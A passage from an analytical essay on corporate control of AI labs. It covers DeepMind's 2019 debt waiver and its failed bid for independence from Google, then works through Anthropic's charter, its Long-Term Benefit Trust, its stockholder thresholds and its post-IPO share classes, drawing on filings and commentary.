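But the waiver mattered to DeepMind's outside creditors. If DeepMind had collapsed at the end of 2018 and all its debts were unsecured, Alphabet companies could have claimed about 85% of the remaining assets, because they were owed £883 million of the £1.04 billion in debt. After the waiver, they would be paid only after the outside creditors, as shareholders are. The practical benefit was small as long as Google kept its promise of support, but suppliers no longer had to rely on that promise alone. On the estimate above, the waiver and the new shares turned a shortfall of £926 million into equity of £237 million, even after another year of heavy losses.

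The article on gogolos offers a third reading, that DeepMind's growth had made it more dependent on Google's money and computing infrastructure. The accounts support the part about money. DeepMind's debts were so much larger than its assets that it could not have continued without its owner, and there was no sign of an outside customer who could replace it. Yet the waiver is weak evidence of growing dependence, because it removed Google's right to demand repayment, which was one way to put pressure on DeepMind. Google hardly needed that right, since Alphabet, as sole owner, could already replace DeepMind's directors or stop buying its research.

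Of the three readings, the bookkeeping one fits the waiver best, but it does not fit the loans themselves. Alphabet had already paid for DeepMind's research, and in 2019 it changed the legal form of that funding from debt to equity.

### The attempt to leave Google's control

Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were seeking more independence from Google. techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarizes a 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson. The founders had suggested, among other ideas, that DeepMind take the same legal structure as a nonprofit. Google rejected the request after years of talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

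The 2019 filings date from the middle of this period, and some of them are consistent with preparations for a separation. A nonprofit that owed Google more than £1 billion would have been independent only in name, so anyone planning to create one would have wanted to clear the debt first. The reorganization also put a new British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, between DeepMind and Alphabet.

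A second new company is more suggestive. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a page on a company-data site, describes a company incorporated on August 30, 2019 and limited by guarantee, with no share capital. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to pay a fixed sum, often £1, if it fails. British charities and other nonprofits often use this form. Two of its directors left in July 2021, about three months after the talks ended, and Valentine Bohan, who later joined the board of DeepMind Technologies, was appointed. The company went into voluntary liquidation in June 2023 and was dissolved in March 2025.

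The timeline does not give the company's purpose, and a group can set up a guarantee company for many reasons, so it would be easy to read too much into this. The next documents to read are its incorporation filings and its two sets of full accounts, which may show what activities it was allowed to carry on and whether it ever had any money.

The registers are much clearer about control, which stayed with Alphabet throughout. Alphabet was the first registered controller of DeepMind Labs, and DeepMind Holdings took over in November 2019, as it did at DeepMind Technologies. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED (12181850)* lists two directors, both in place since August 30, 2019: Kenneth Yi, an attorney with an address at Google's New York office, and Paul Manicle, a regional controller based in Dublin. No founder of DeepMind has sat on that board. Google controlled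 the new holding company from the first day, even if it was meant as a step toward independence.

The filings don't show why the talks failed or what either side offered. Companies do not have to register drafts of a deal they never sign, and any private agreement between Google and the founders would not be at Companies House either. Olson's reporting remains the main source for these details.

The accounts indicate how much independence would have cost. In 2020, the last full year of the talks, DeepMind spent £780 million and sold its services only to Google companies. A nonprofit DeepMind would have needed donors or customers willing to pay that much every year, or a long-term research contract with Google, which would have kept it dependent on Google's money even though Google no longer owned it.

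## Reading Anthropic's charter as filed in Delaware from 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's founders wrote limits on their investors' power into the company's charter early on, while DeepMind's founders asked Google for legal independence after selling it their company, and were refused. The first version of Anthropic's charter, from 2021, committed the company to a public benefit. A 2023 amendment created special shares that let outside trustees elect some of the directors. Readers can compare the versions to see roughly when each rule appeared and whether it later became weaker.

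Most of the charter deals with dividends, the conversion of preferred shares and the order in which investors get paid. Four parts affect who controls the company. Article III states the company's purpose, Article IV(D) sets out the rights of the trustees' shares, Article VIII covers the make-up of the board, and an article near the end sets the votes needed for amendments. A file-comparison program will find changed wording in minutes, but it helps less with capitalized terms such as "Founders", whose definitions may be in a private contract.

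### The purpose clause

In the 2021 charter, Anthropic's public benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison found that every later version up to 2024 ends with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has kept that purpose since, and it appears in the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, shortly before the listing.

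The new ending is broader. Preventing a disaster is clearly a long-term benefit but not obviously a cultural, social or technological improvement, so directors who hold back a dangerous model can justify the decision more easily under the newer clause. The broader wording also helps directors who want to release a model quickly, because they can argue that it will benefit humanity in the long run. Neither version mentions safety, forbids any particular conduct or defines "responsibly".

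Anthropic describes its aims differently outside the charter. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, quotes a line from Anthropic's filings about helping to "bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI. But the directors' legal duty is to consider the benefit stated in the charter.

### What Delaware law requires of the directors

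Delaware's General Corporation Law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit, but does not rank or weight them. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed, free of personal conflicts, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

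This standard is easy to meet. A board would probably satisfy it whether it shelved a profitable model because it seemed dangerous or released the model after considering the danger.

The duty matters more when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, his price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest and declined. Anthropic's board could likewise turn down a generous bid from a buyer who planned to shut down the company's safety research, though the law would not force it to.

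At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The law does not require an outside assessor, so the board can judge the company against standards it chose itself. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic could lawfully have shared any statements from its first years only with its stockholders.

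Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is public. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, promises in the foreword to issue a new one every year, though the statute requires one only every two years. The report assesses Anthropic under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits widely, and closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Experts who spoke to ABC News thought the company still had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. They also had few precedents to go on, because the public benefit corporations already trading on stock markets, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller.

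Only stockholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce the duty to balance. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, listing would lower the required holding from $20 billion to $2 million. Anthropic's threshold fell in this way when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Before then, only insiders and large investors, or groups of them, could realistically have sued, but now a medium-sized fund can too.

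A lawsuit would still be hard to win given the lenient standard, and directors without a conflict of interest would rarely have to pay damages. People outside the company cannot bring such a lawsuit. Someone harmed by one of Anthropic's models might sue over the injury under other laws, but under Delaware law, a charter's promise to benefit humanity does not give the public a right to enforce it against the directors in court.

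### Class T stock and the Trust's directors

Anthropic acknowledged this gap when it announced the Trust in 2023. It wrote that PBC status allowed directors to consider the public but left them accountable to stockholders, who alone could elect, remove or sue them. Its solution was to make the Trust a stockholder with no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic and its lawyers redesigned it as a trust. When the company closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended the charter to create a class of shares, Class T, for the Trust alone. The same amendment gave Series C and later investors a director of their own.

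Class T stock carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article from October 2023, the Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, a majority. The article is by John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three had helped Anthropic design the Trust.

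The charter tied these steps to time and fundraising. The last one was due on the "Final Phase-In Date", defined as May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. AI Lab Watch reported that the Trust would gain its second seat in July 2024 and its third in November 2024. The November date implies that the board made its determination around March 2024. Because Anthropic raised the money so quickly, the Trust gained the right to a majority about two and a half years before the 2027 deadline.

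The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The charter states how many directors the Trust may elect, but readers have to check the company's announcements to find out how many it has elected.

The Trust also receives advance notice of some major decisions. From July 2024, Anthropic had to notify it five calendar days before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the total votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the September 2026 charter, also lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice does not give the Trust a veto, so to stop a sale the trustees would have to persuade their directors to oppose it, or replace those directors, before the notice period ran out.

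Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, thought he would have preferred a trigger of 2% of the votes, but said he did not know how much trouble this would cause the company. His concern was reasonable, because under a 50% trigger a buyer could acquire nearly half the votes before the Trust was entitled to a warning.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. According to Stein-Perlman and loops, the charter lets the Trust block decisions only through the directors it elects.

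### The votes needed to change the Trust's rights

The version of the charter that AI Lab Watch wrote about on June 12, 2024 sets out the "supermajorities" of stockholders that could, with the board's approval, change the Trust's rights without the trustees' consent. The charter calls the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could reach this threshold in either of two ways, and it rose in November 2025, one year after the Final Phase-In Date.

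| Whose approval | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Route 1 (all three groups)** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Route 2** | | |
| All voting stock except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| **Required with either route** | | |
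| Board of directors | At least 75% | At least 75% |

The March 2025 charter kept the higher set of stockholder thresholds. The Series A threshold in that set is very slightly lower than the earlier one, because it changed from a majority to "at least 50%".

The first route was easier than the word "supermajority" suggests. Suppose founders hold 20 of a company's 100 votes, Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 50, and employees 20. Before November 2025, slightly more than half of each of the first three groups would have been enough, so a minority of just over 40 votes could have met the stockholder threshold. From November 2025, the same company would need 57.5 votes by the first route and 85 by the second. This invented example helps explain why Stein-Perlman thought that if Anthropic had meant these rules when it spoke of supermajorities, its description was "odd and misleading".

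The first route to amending the Trust's rights always required the consent of founders who held most of the founders' shares. The second did not, but from November 2025 any group with more than 15% of the votes could block it. If the founders held more than 15% and voted together, investors could not have used either route without them. The founders, who also managed the company, would then have been deciding whether to keep a check on it.

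An amendment also needed the votes of 75% of the board, which means four directors on a full board of five. Once the Trust had elected two directors, the other three could not pass an amendment without the vote of at least one of the Trust's two. Stein-Perlman expected the Trust to gain a great deal of protection when it had three of the five seats, but by this arithmetic two would have been enough.

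Vacancies could undo the protection. In mid-2024, one seat was empty and Kreps was the only director the Trust had elected. If the 75% was a share of the directors in office, the other three could have reached it without Kreps.

Stein-Perlman also noticed a provision that seemed to make these thresholds pointless. As he read Article IV(D), the Class T stock would exist until the Trust decided to convert it into ordinary shares, and while it existed, Anthropic could not take away its holder's powers. Yet the amendment article set out the votes needed to change those powers. He suspected he had misunderstood the text. Perhaps Article IV(D) stops the company from acting alone, while the amendment article allows stockholders and the board to act together.

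The September 2026 charter raises the same problem. In it, loops found that converting Class T stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other share classes, and found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. Anthropic may have removed the amendment route by then, or loops and Stein-Perlman may have read similar wording differently. Comparing the amendment articles of the 2024 and 2026 versions could settle the question, since the conversion rule seems to have required the Trust's agreement in both.

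### The 61% clause and its removal

Sometime between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a clause on board decisions. For certain matters, the board might need, in addition to an ordinary majority, the vote of either the "Electing Preferred Director", whom preferred stockholders elect, or at least 61% of the directors in office.

Even with all three of its seats filled, the Trust's directors would have made up 60% of the five-member board, so they could not have approved any of these matters by themselves. They would have needed a fourth vote, from the preferred stockholders' director or someone else. The clause limited what the Trust's majority could make the company do, but the majority could still vote proposals down.

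How much this clause mattered depends on the matters listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, a private contract between Anthropic and its investors. The person who bought and scanned the March 2025 charter worried that the list might include dismissing the chief executive. The worry was reasonable, because venture investors often ask for a say in hiring and firing executives. If the list did include this, the Trust's directors could not have used their most important power on their own. If it covered only matters such as large loans, the clause was routine protection for investors.

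By September 2026 the clause was gone. According to loops, the preferred stockholders' director kept one special role in the charter. If that director does not approve certain new issues of shares, such as those under a new employee stock plan, anti-dilution provisions take effect. When a company issues shares at a low price, such provisions typically compensate preferred investors by letting them convert their shares into more common stock.

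The removal probably strengthened the Trust's directors, though the charter alone is not proof. Under Delaware law, one director can have more voting power than another only if the charter provides for it, which may be why the clause was there. But since 2024 the law has expressly allowed a company to promise its stockholders by contract that it will not take certain actions without their approval. Investors could therefore have given up their veto in the charter and kept a similar one in a private agreement.

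The September amendment also merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. This left the Trust's rights unchanged, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class as a whole, however many shares it contains. Even 1,000 shares were too few to reach the 2% of outstanding shares that Delaware required for a lawsuit over the duty to balance, so before the listing the Trust would have needed other stockholders to join it.

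### The board before the listing

Anthropic's board had grown from five seats to seven by the September 2026 charter. The table lists the board's members in early October, according to loops.

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common stock | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

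Dario Amodei is the chief executive. Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, which invested in Anthropic, and Hastings co-founded Netflix. Anthropic introduced Narasimhan as chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In its announcement about Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, Anthropic did not mention who had elected him, and loops worked it out by elimination. The vacancy arose in May 2026, when Kreps resigned.

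The Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was empty, so its three directors were only half of the six in office. The charter gives the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie, if the chief executive is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the board had split between the Trust's directors and the rest, Dario Amodei would normally have decided the matter. He presumably could not have used the extra vote on a motion to dismiss him, but a tied motion fails, so he would have stayed. The Trust could have gained its majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

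### The dispute over whether the Trust was powerless

Before he ordered the charter, Stein-Perlman had argued that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic and its lawyers had both disclosed that stockholders could change the Trust without its consent, but neither had given the percentages required. He reasoned that a few large investors, possibly Amazon and Google, might own enough of the company to remove the Trust's powers as soon as it did something they disliked. They might never have to, because trustees who knew about the threat could decide not to provoke them.

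He also reasoned that Anthropic could have published the percentages with little difficulty, so it was probably withholding them because they would look bad. He objected to Anthropic taking credit for the Trust while withholding the information outsiders needed to judge it. He did not claim that trustees should be beyond anyone's control.

The charter gave the thresholds and contained no obvious trap, which Stein-Perlman called "a small positive update", but it did not show who owned the voting shares. By late 2025 it was public that neither Amazon nor Google held voting shares, so the two investors he had named could not have voted to strip the Trust of its powers. This made his original scenario much less likely, but it was still unclear what the founders and the remaining investors might do together.

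The Trust's designers had already defended the stockholders' power. Morley and colleagues, writing as the company's lawyers, called it "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions, suited to an experiment nobody had tried before. They said the required majority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. In its own announcement, Anthropic said it expected most changes to be made with the trustees' agreement. There is a good case for some check on the trustees, because people who choose their own successors could become careless or pursue their own aims. But that does not show that the thresholds were high enough, and the designers did not publish them.

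The Trust Agreement, the Trust's founding contract, gave the company and groups of long-standing stockholders the power to "enforce" the Trust. Stein-Perlman feared that they could use it to control the trustees. A more ordinary explanation is that someone had to be able to sue if the trustees broke the rules. In most trusts the beneficiaries can do this, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", set up to pursue an aim, and has no beneficiaries, so its founders had to give the role to someone else. Stein-Perlman later heard a similar account from someone independent, who told him that the power mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He welcomed this but had not confirmed it. Even if this explanation is right, the people best placed to sue the trustees were the company and its investors, not the public the Trust is meant to serve.

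In a later online exchange with critics, an Anthropic employee called it "simply false" that the company's leaders controlled appointments to the board. The employee said that the Trust's shares could elect a majority of the board, and that changing that would require either the Trust's approval or extremely difficult amendments. The employee added that trustees received reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, and that commentators had badly misunderstood who owned which shares.

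One critic accepted that the Trust had formal control but doubted that it had much influence in practice, because the trustees were part-time, had left seats empty for long periods, and had chosen directors with little background in AI safety. The employee replied that the charter set no deadline for filling a seat and that it was better to take a few months to find the right person. By then the two sides largely agreed on what the charter allowed, but they still disagreed about how the trustees would behave in a conflict with management, which no charter can settle.

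The charter could not fully settle the legal question either, because it relied on three contracts that Anthropic had not published. Delaware law allows a charter to depend on outside facts or documents, provided the charter states how they take effect. This lets the company keep the details out of a public file.

The first was the Trust Agreement, which governed how trustees took office and left it, and how stockholders could amend the Trust itself. Morley and colleagues wrote that the agreement and the charter followed the same amendment procedures, which suggests similar stockholder thresholds. But a charter amendment also needed approval from 75% of the board. If stockholders could change the Trust Agreement without the board, they could have left the Class T shares untouched and changed the rules for the trustees who voted them. Stein-Perlman thought most of the stockholders' real power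 over the Trust would come from the agreement.

The second was the Voting Agreement, in which some stockholders promise one another how they will vote. It defined "Founder", and therefore whose shares counted toward the first amendment route. The charter also exempts the Trust's entry into the Voting Agreement from its rules on transferring Class T shares. loops took this to imply that the Trust was a party to the agreement, which raised the possibility that it had agreed to elect directors in a certain way. If so, the Trust might have had less choice in filling its four seats than the charter suggested.

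The third contract was the Investors' Rights Agreement, which listed the matters covered by the 61% clause. In the October 7 post, loops urged Anthropic to publish the other two without waiting for the stock market listing. Two weeks later, Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic released the Trust Agreement with its prospectus on October 26, 2026, more than two years after Stein-Perlman asked for it.

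## Working out who controls Anthropic after its stock market listing

Who controls Anthropic now depends on the decision being made. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, it replaced its September charter with one that kept the Trust's right to elect most of the directors and gave the seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most other questions. The new charter also created a class of stock for employees.

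Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits to the October S-1. Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 are charter and bylaw documents, 99.1 is the Trust Agreement and 99.2 is the founders' agreement. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites Exhibit 3.1 of the amended S-1 for the charter Anthropic had as a private company, so a reader who relies on that exhibit will get rules that no longer apply. Newly listed companies usually file a Form 8-K with the charter that took effect at the listing, and the final prospectus describes its terms in ordinary prose.

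Delaware law sets the minimum vote for most charter changes. A company can require a larger vote in its charter's amendment article, and Anthropic can set further conditions in the Trust Agreement, so finding the exact threshold for a change requires checking both.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

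| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors; no general vote | None |
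| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The general vote covers whatever the company submits to stockholders as a whole, including shareholder proposals and the election of three directors, but not the Trust's four seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's four seats as if they were parts of one total.

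When Anthropic created Class T, the Trust's shares represented a very small financial claim, Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023. Under the listing terms, they represent no financial claim, and the class has no expiry date.

Nonvoting Class N stock generally becomes voting Class A stock when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, so selling both stakes to such buyers would turn 28% of the company's stock into voting stock. The founders would still have 50.1% of the votes, but the other Class A investors would have to share the remaining 49.9% with the buyers. Anthropic also set up a Public Benefit Fund, which holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company. Bilanz described the fund as a source of donations to nonprofits or other support for the company's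 mission. Its shares don't add to anyone's votes as long as the fund keeps them.

### How one share outvotes the rest

In a typical founder-controlled company, the founders hold stock with ten or twenty votes a share. Their control weakens as they sell stock and as the company issues more to others. Class F avoids this because its number of votes is not fixed.

If the Class F share has F votes and everyone else holds V votes, the Class F share's fraction of the total is F / (F + V). Setting this equal to 0.501 gives F = (0.501 / 0.499) × V, or about 1.004 votes for each vote held by others. If there were 12 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 12.05 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 13.05 billion votes.

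The founders also hold Class A stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion in all. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so there were around 17 billion shares before the offering, and the founders owned about a tenth of them. At least a third of the stock is Class N, so the founders probably have about 14% of Class A. That gives them another 7% of the general vote, for a total of roughly 57%.

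Public investors therefore have very little say. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. Unequal voting rights are common in new listings, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders did not always have this majority. In September 2026 the company was asking existing shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

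The share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its first members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and their co-founders Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. A majority of the founders who are still members decides how to vote the share. At the start, any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, and Dario Amodei cannot do so alone.

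If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes generally follow the split among Class A votes. For example, when Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favor of a proposal, the Class F votes do too, so the Class A stockholders decide the outcome. Deadlock becomes more likely after the first founder leaves, because six people can split three to three, while seven can deadlock only if someone abstains.

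### What happens as the founders leave

A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over Class F, according to Lichtenberg. For someone with 240 million shares, the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offer price of $83. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%, so they could all keep the pledge without losing that say.

Class F ends once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, Class F keeps its full 50.1%, so control can become more concentrated as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them could direct the full 50.1%.

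After that, Class A stockholders would hold the entire general vote and could choose three of the seven directors, though not all at once. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, reported that the board would divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. Only one group would come up for election each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. Because the Trust would still elect four directors, even a bidder who bought every Class A share could not win a board majority through elections.

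Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That seems right about formal power. The Trust would be the only stockholder able to choose a majority of the board, and thousands of public investors would struggle to coordinate even over the other three seats. But under Delaware law, stockholders can usually remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the Trust's own directors had staggered terms and the charter made no exception for them, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who ignored their concerns.

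### Votes that belong to two charities

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can also vote stock that he doesn't own. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies in which charities that hold Anthropic shares authorize Amodei to vote those shares for them. A shareholder can normally withdraw a proxy, but not if it is irrevocable.

These votes make no difference to a general vote while a majority of the founders agree, because Class F wins by itself. They would matter if the founders deadlocked or Class F ended. Suppose the two charities held 2% of Class A stock. Their votes would normally make up about 1% of the total, but in a deadlock they would also influence how Class F's votes were divided, so they would count for about 2%.

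The founders' pledges could make such proxies more important. If other charities that received founders' shares signed similar documents, Amodei could still vote those shares after the founders had given them away. The two existing proxies don't bind future recipients, but they are worth reading to find out whether the votes belong to Amodei personally or to whoever is chief executive. If they are his personally, he could keep them after the board had dismissed him.

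### The trustees and how they are chosen

The Trust has five positions, and one was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Lichtenberg names the four trustees in office in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, heads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
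- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

Chris Stubbs joined the trust in October, days before the prospectus came out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock market listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's unusual governance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustee biographies Lichtenberg gives cover the last three fields much better than AI safety.

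Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, so with four in office, three can fill the fifth position. The rule Zinner describes requires them to notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee first, but not to get its consent. Anthropic had earlier said that trustees chose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", which left unclear how much influence the company had.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic and its president, sits on the committee that receives notice of a board candidate before the trustees vote. Nasdaq requires most listed companies to have independent directors choose board nominees, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. KSL reported that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and that it used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee. She can try to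 change the trustees' minds about a candidate, but the notice does not give her a veto.

Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who has stopped doing the work. They may also discourage dissent if the trustees decide on one another's renewals, because someone who is often in the minority could lose the position within a year. The group has already changed quickly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs whose appointment Anthropic had announced, was not among the four trustees in October. The removal clause in Exhibit 99.1 is the place to check whether a trustee can be dismissed mid-term, and by whom.

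### Dismissing the chief executive

The board decides whether to dismiss the chief executive. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting, so with all seven seats filled and everyone present, four votes could remove Dario Amodei. The Trust's four directors could do this without the three chosen in the general vote, but only if all four agreed.

The founders could not use Class F to block the dismissal, because stockholders don't vote on it. They also could not easily replace the directors who voted for it. Under Delaware law, only the class of stock that elects a director can remove that director without cause, and the Trust holds the class that elects these four directors.

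Trustees cannot dismiss him themselves. According to Popular AI, the S-1 expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy, so they can act only by giving advice and choosing directors. If their directors refused to act, the trustees would have to replace enough of them and wait for the new ones to vote.

The Trust's majority also depends on having all four seats filled. It has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, Zinner writes, but one of the seats requires additional approval. If someone on the founders' side has the power to give that approval, the Trust can count on filling only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

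One of the Trust's seats was still empty in early October, so its directors were one vote short of being able to dismiss Amodei by themselves. If that seat was the one that needed extra approval, anyone able to withhold the approval could have kept the Trust from a majority by doing so.

Amodei could also lose his job as chief executive and stay on the board. Directors can't vote one another out under Delaware law, and the common stockholders, not the Trust, elected him before the listing. Assuming he now holds one of the three seats filled by the general vote, removing him would take either a majority of the founders or, if they were deadlocked, a majority of Class A votes. The new chief executive might have to report to a board that included Amodei, and the founders could still re-elect him each year.

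### Changing the public benefit clause

Delaware law requires at least two steps to change the clause that states Anthropic's public benefit. The board must approve and recommend the amendment, and then holders of a majority of the voting power entitled to vote on it must agree. Stockholders can't start the process themselves. Until 2020, Delaware required two-thirds of the votes for a public benefit corporation to drop or change its benefit, but the general majority rule now applies.

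The founders could provide the stockholder majority with their Class F shares alone. They could also block any change, since everyone else together has at most 49.9% of the votes. Other Class A investors could do neither as long as the founders agreed among themselves.

The board is therefore the main obstacle to an amendment the founders wanted. If all four of the Trust's directors were in place and voted against the amendment, it would fail four to three. So under the default rules, changing the company's purpose requires agreement from a majority of the founders and at least one of the Trust's directors.

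An empty seat could weaken this protection more than it weakens the power to dismiss the chief executive. In September the charter gave the chief executive an extra vote in a tie. If that rule survived the listing and the board split three to three on a new purpose clause, Amodei could break the tie in favor of the amendment, and the founders could then approve it with Class F. The Trust could prevent this by filling its fourth seat, if it had any approval it needed to do so. The final charter is worth checking for the tie-break and for any higher board voting threshold that would make it irrelevant.

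A higher stockholder threshold would make the founders depend on other investors. If the charter required two-thirds of the general vote, Class F alone would leave the founders 16.6 percentage points short. To make up the difference, they would need about a third of all Class A votes, and they probably hold 14% of those votes already. The rest would have to come from other investors, who would be voting on whether to loosen a commitment that can reduce their returns.

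Employees may also have a vote. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", and the purpose clause would be an obvious one to include. If it is included, employees could also block an amendment that the founders and board had approved.

### Abolishing or overriding the Trust

The founders cannot abolish the Trust with their 50.1% alone. The board would first have to approve any amendment removing the Trust's right to elect directors, and directors elected by the Trust normally hold the majority. Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that harms its powers. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could veto the amendment even if the board and every other stockholder supported it.

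Lawyers sometimes get around a class vote with a merger, in which the old company's shares become shares of a new one with different rights. This too needs the board's approval, so it would work against the Trust only if at least one of the Trust's directors cooperated or one of its board seats was empty. A well-drafted charter would also give Class T a separate vote on mergers.

An override would therefore most likely have to come from the Trust Agreement. Having found nothing in the September charter that let stockholders overrule the Trust, loops likewise reasoned that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust "must live in the LTBT [the Trust] itself". Because the trustees hold the Class T share subject to the agreement's terms, the agreement might do what an ordinary amendment cannot, such as require them to surrender or convert the share after a particular vote.

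Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. The description of the share classes supports this but does not prove it. Class F covers matters that go to stockholders generally and excludes the election of the Trust's directors. Class E has no economic value and no general vote, so Anthropic must have created it to give employees a separate say in a few decisions. Overruling the Trust is most likely one of them. If the founders could do that alone, it would be hard to see why employees needed a special class of stock.

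The reading would fail in practice if an override also needed the board's approval, because the Trust's directors could then vote the override down, as they could an ordinary amendment. This is a realistic possibility, since the 2024 charter required 75% of the board to approve changes to the Trust's rights. The employees' vote would also be much easier to win if it required a simple majority of the Class E votes cast rather than three-quarters of all Class E shares, since many shareholders might not vote.

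| Decision | Who must agree | Minimum vote | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | Majority of directors at the meeting | Three general directors plus one of the Trust's |
| Change the public benefit clause | The board, then stockholders | Majority of directors, then of the general vote | The Trust's four directors; the founders |
| Abolish the Trust by amending the charter | The board, stockholders and the Trust | As above, plus the Class T share | The Trust; the founders |
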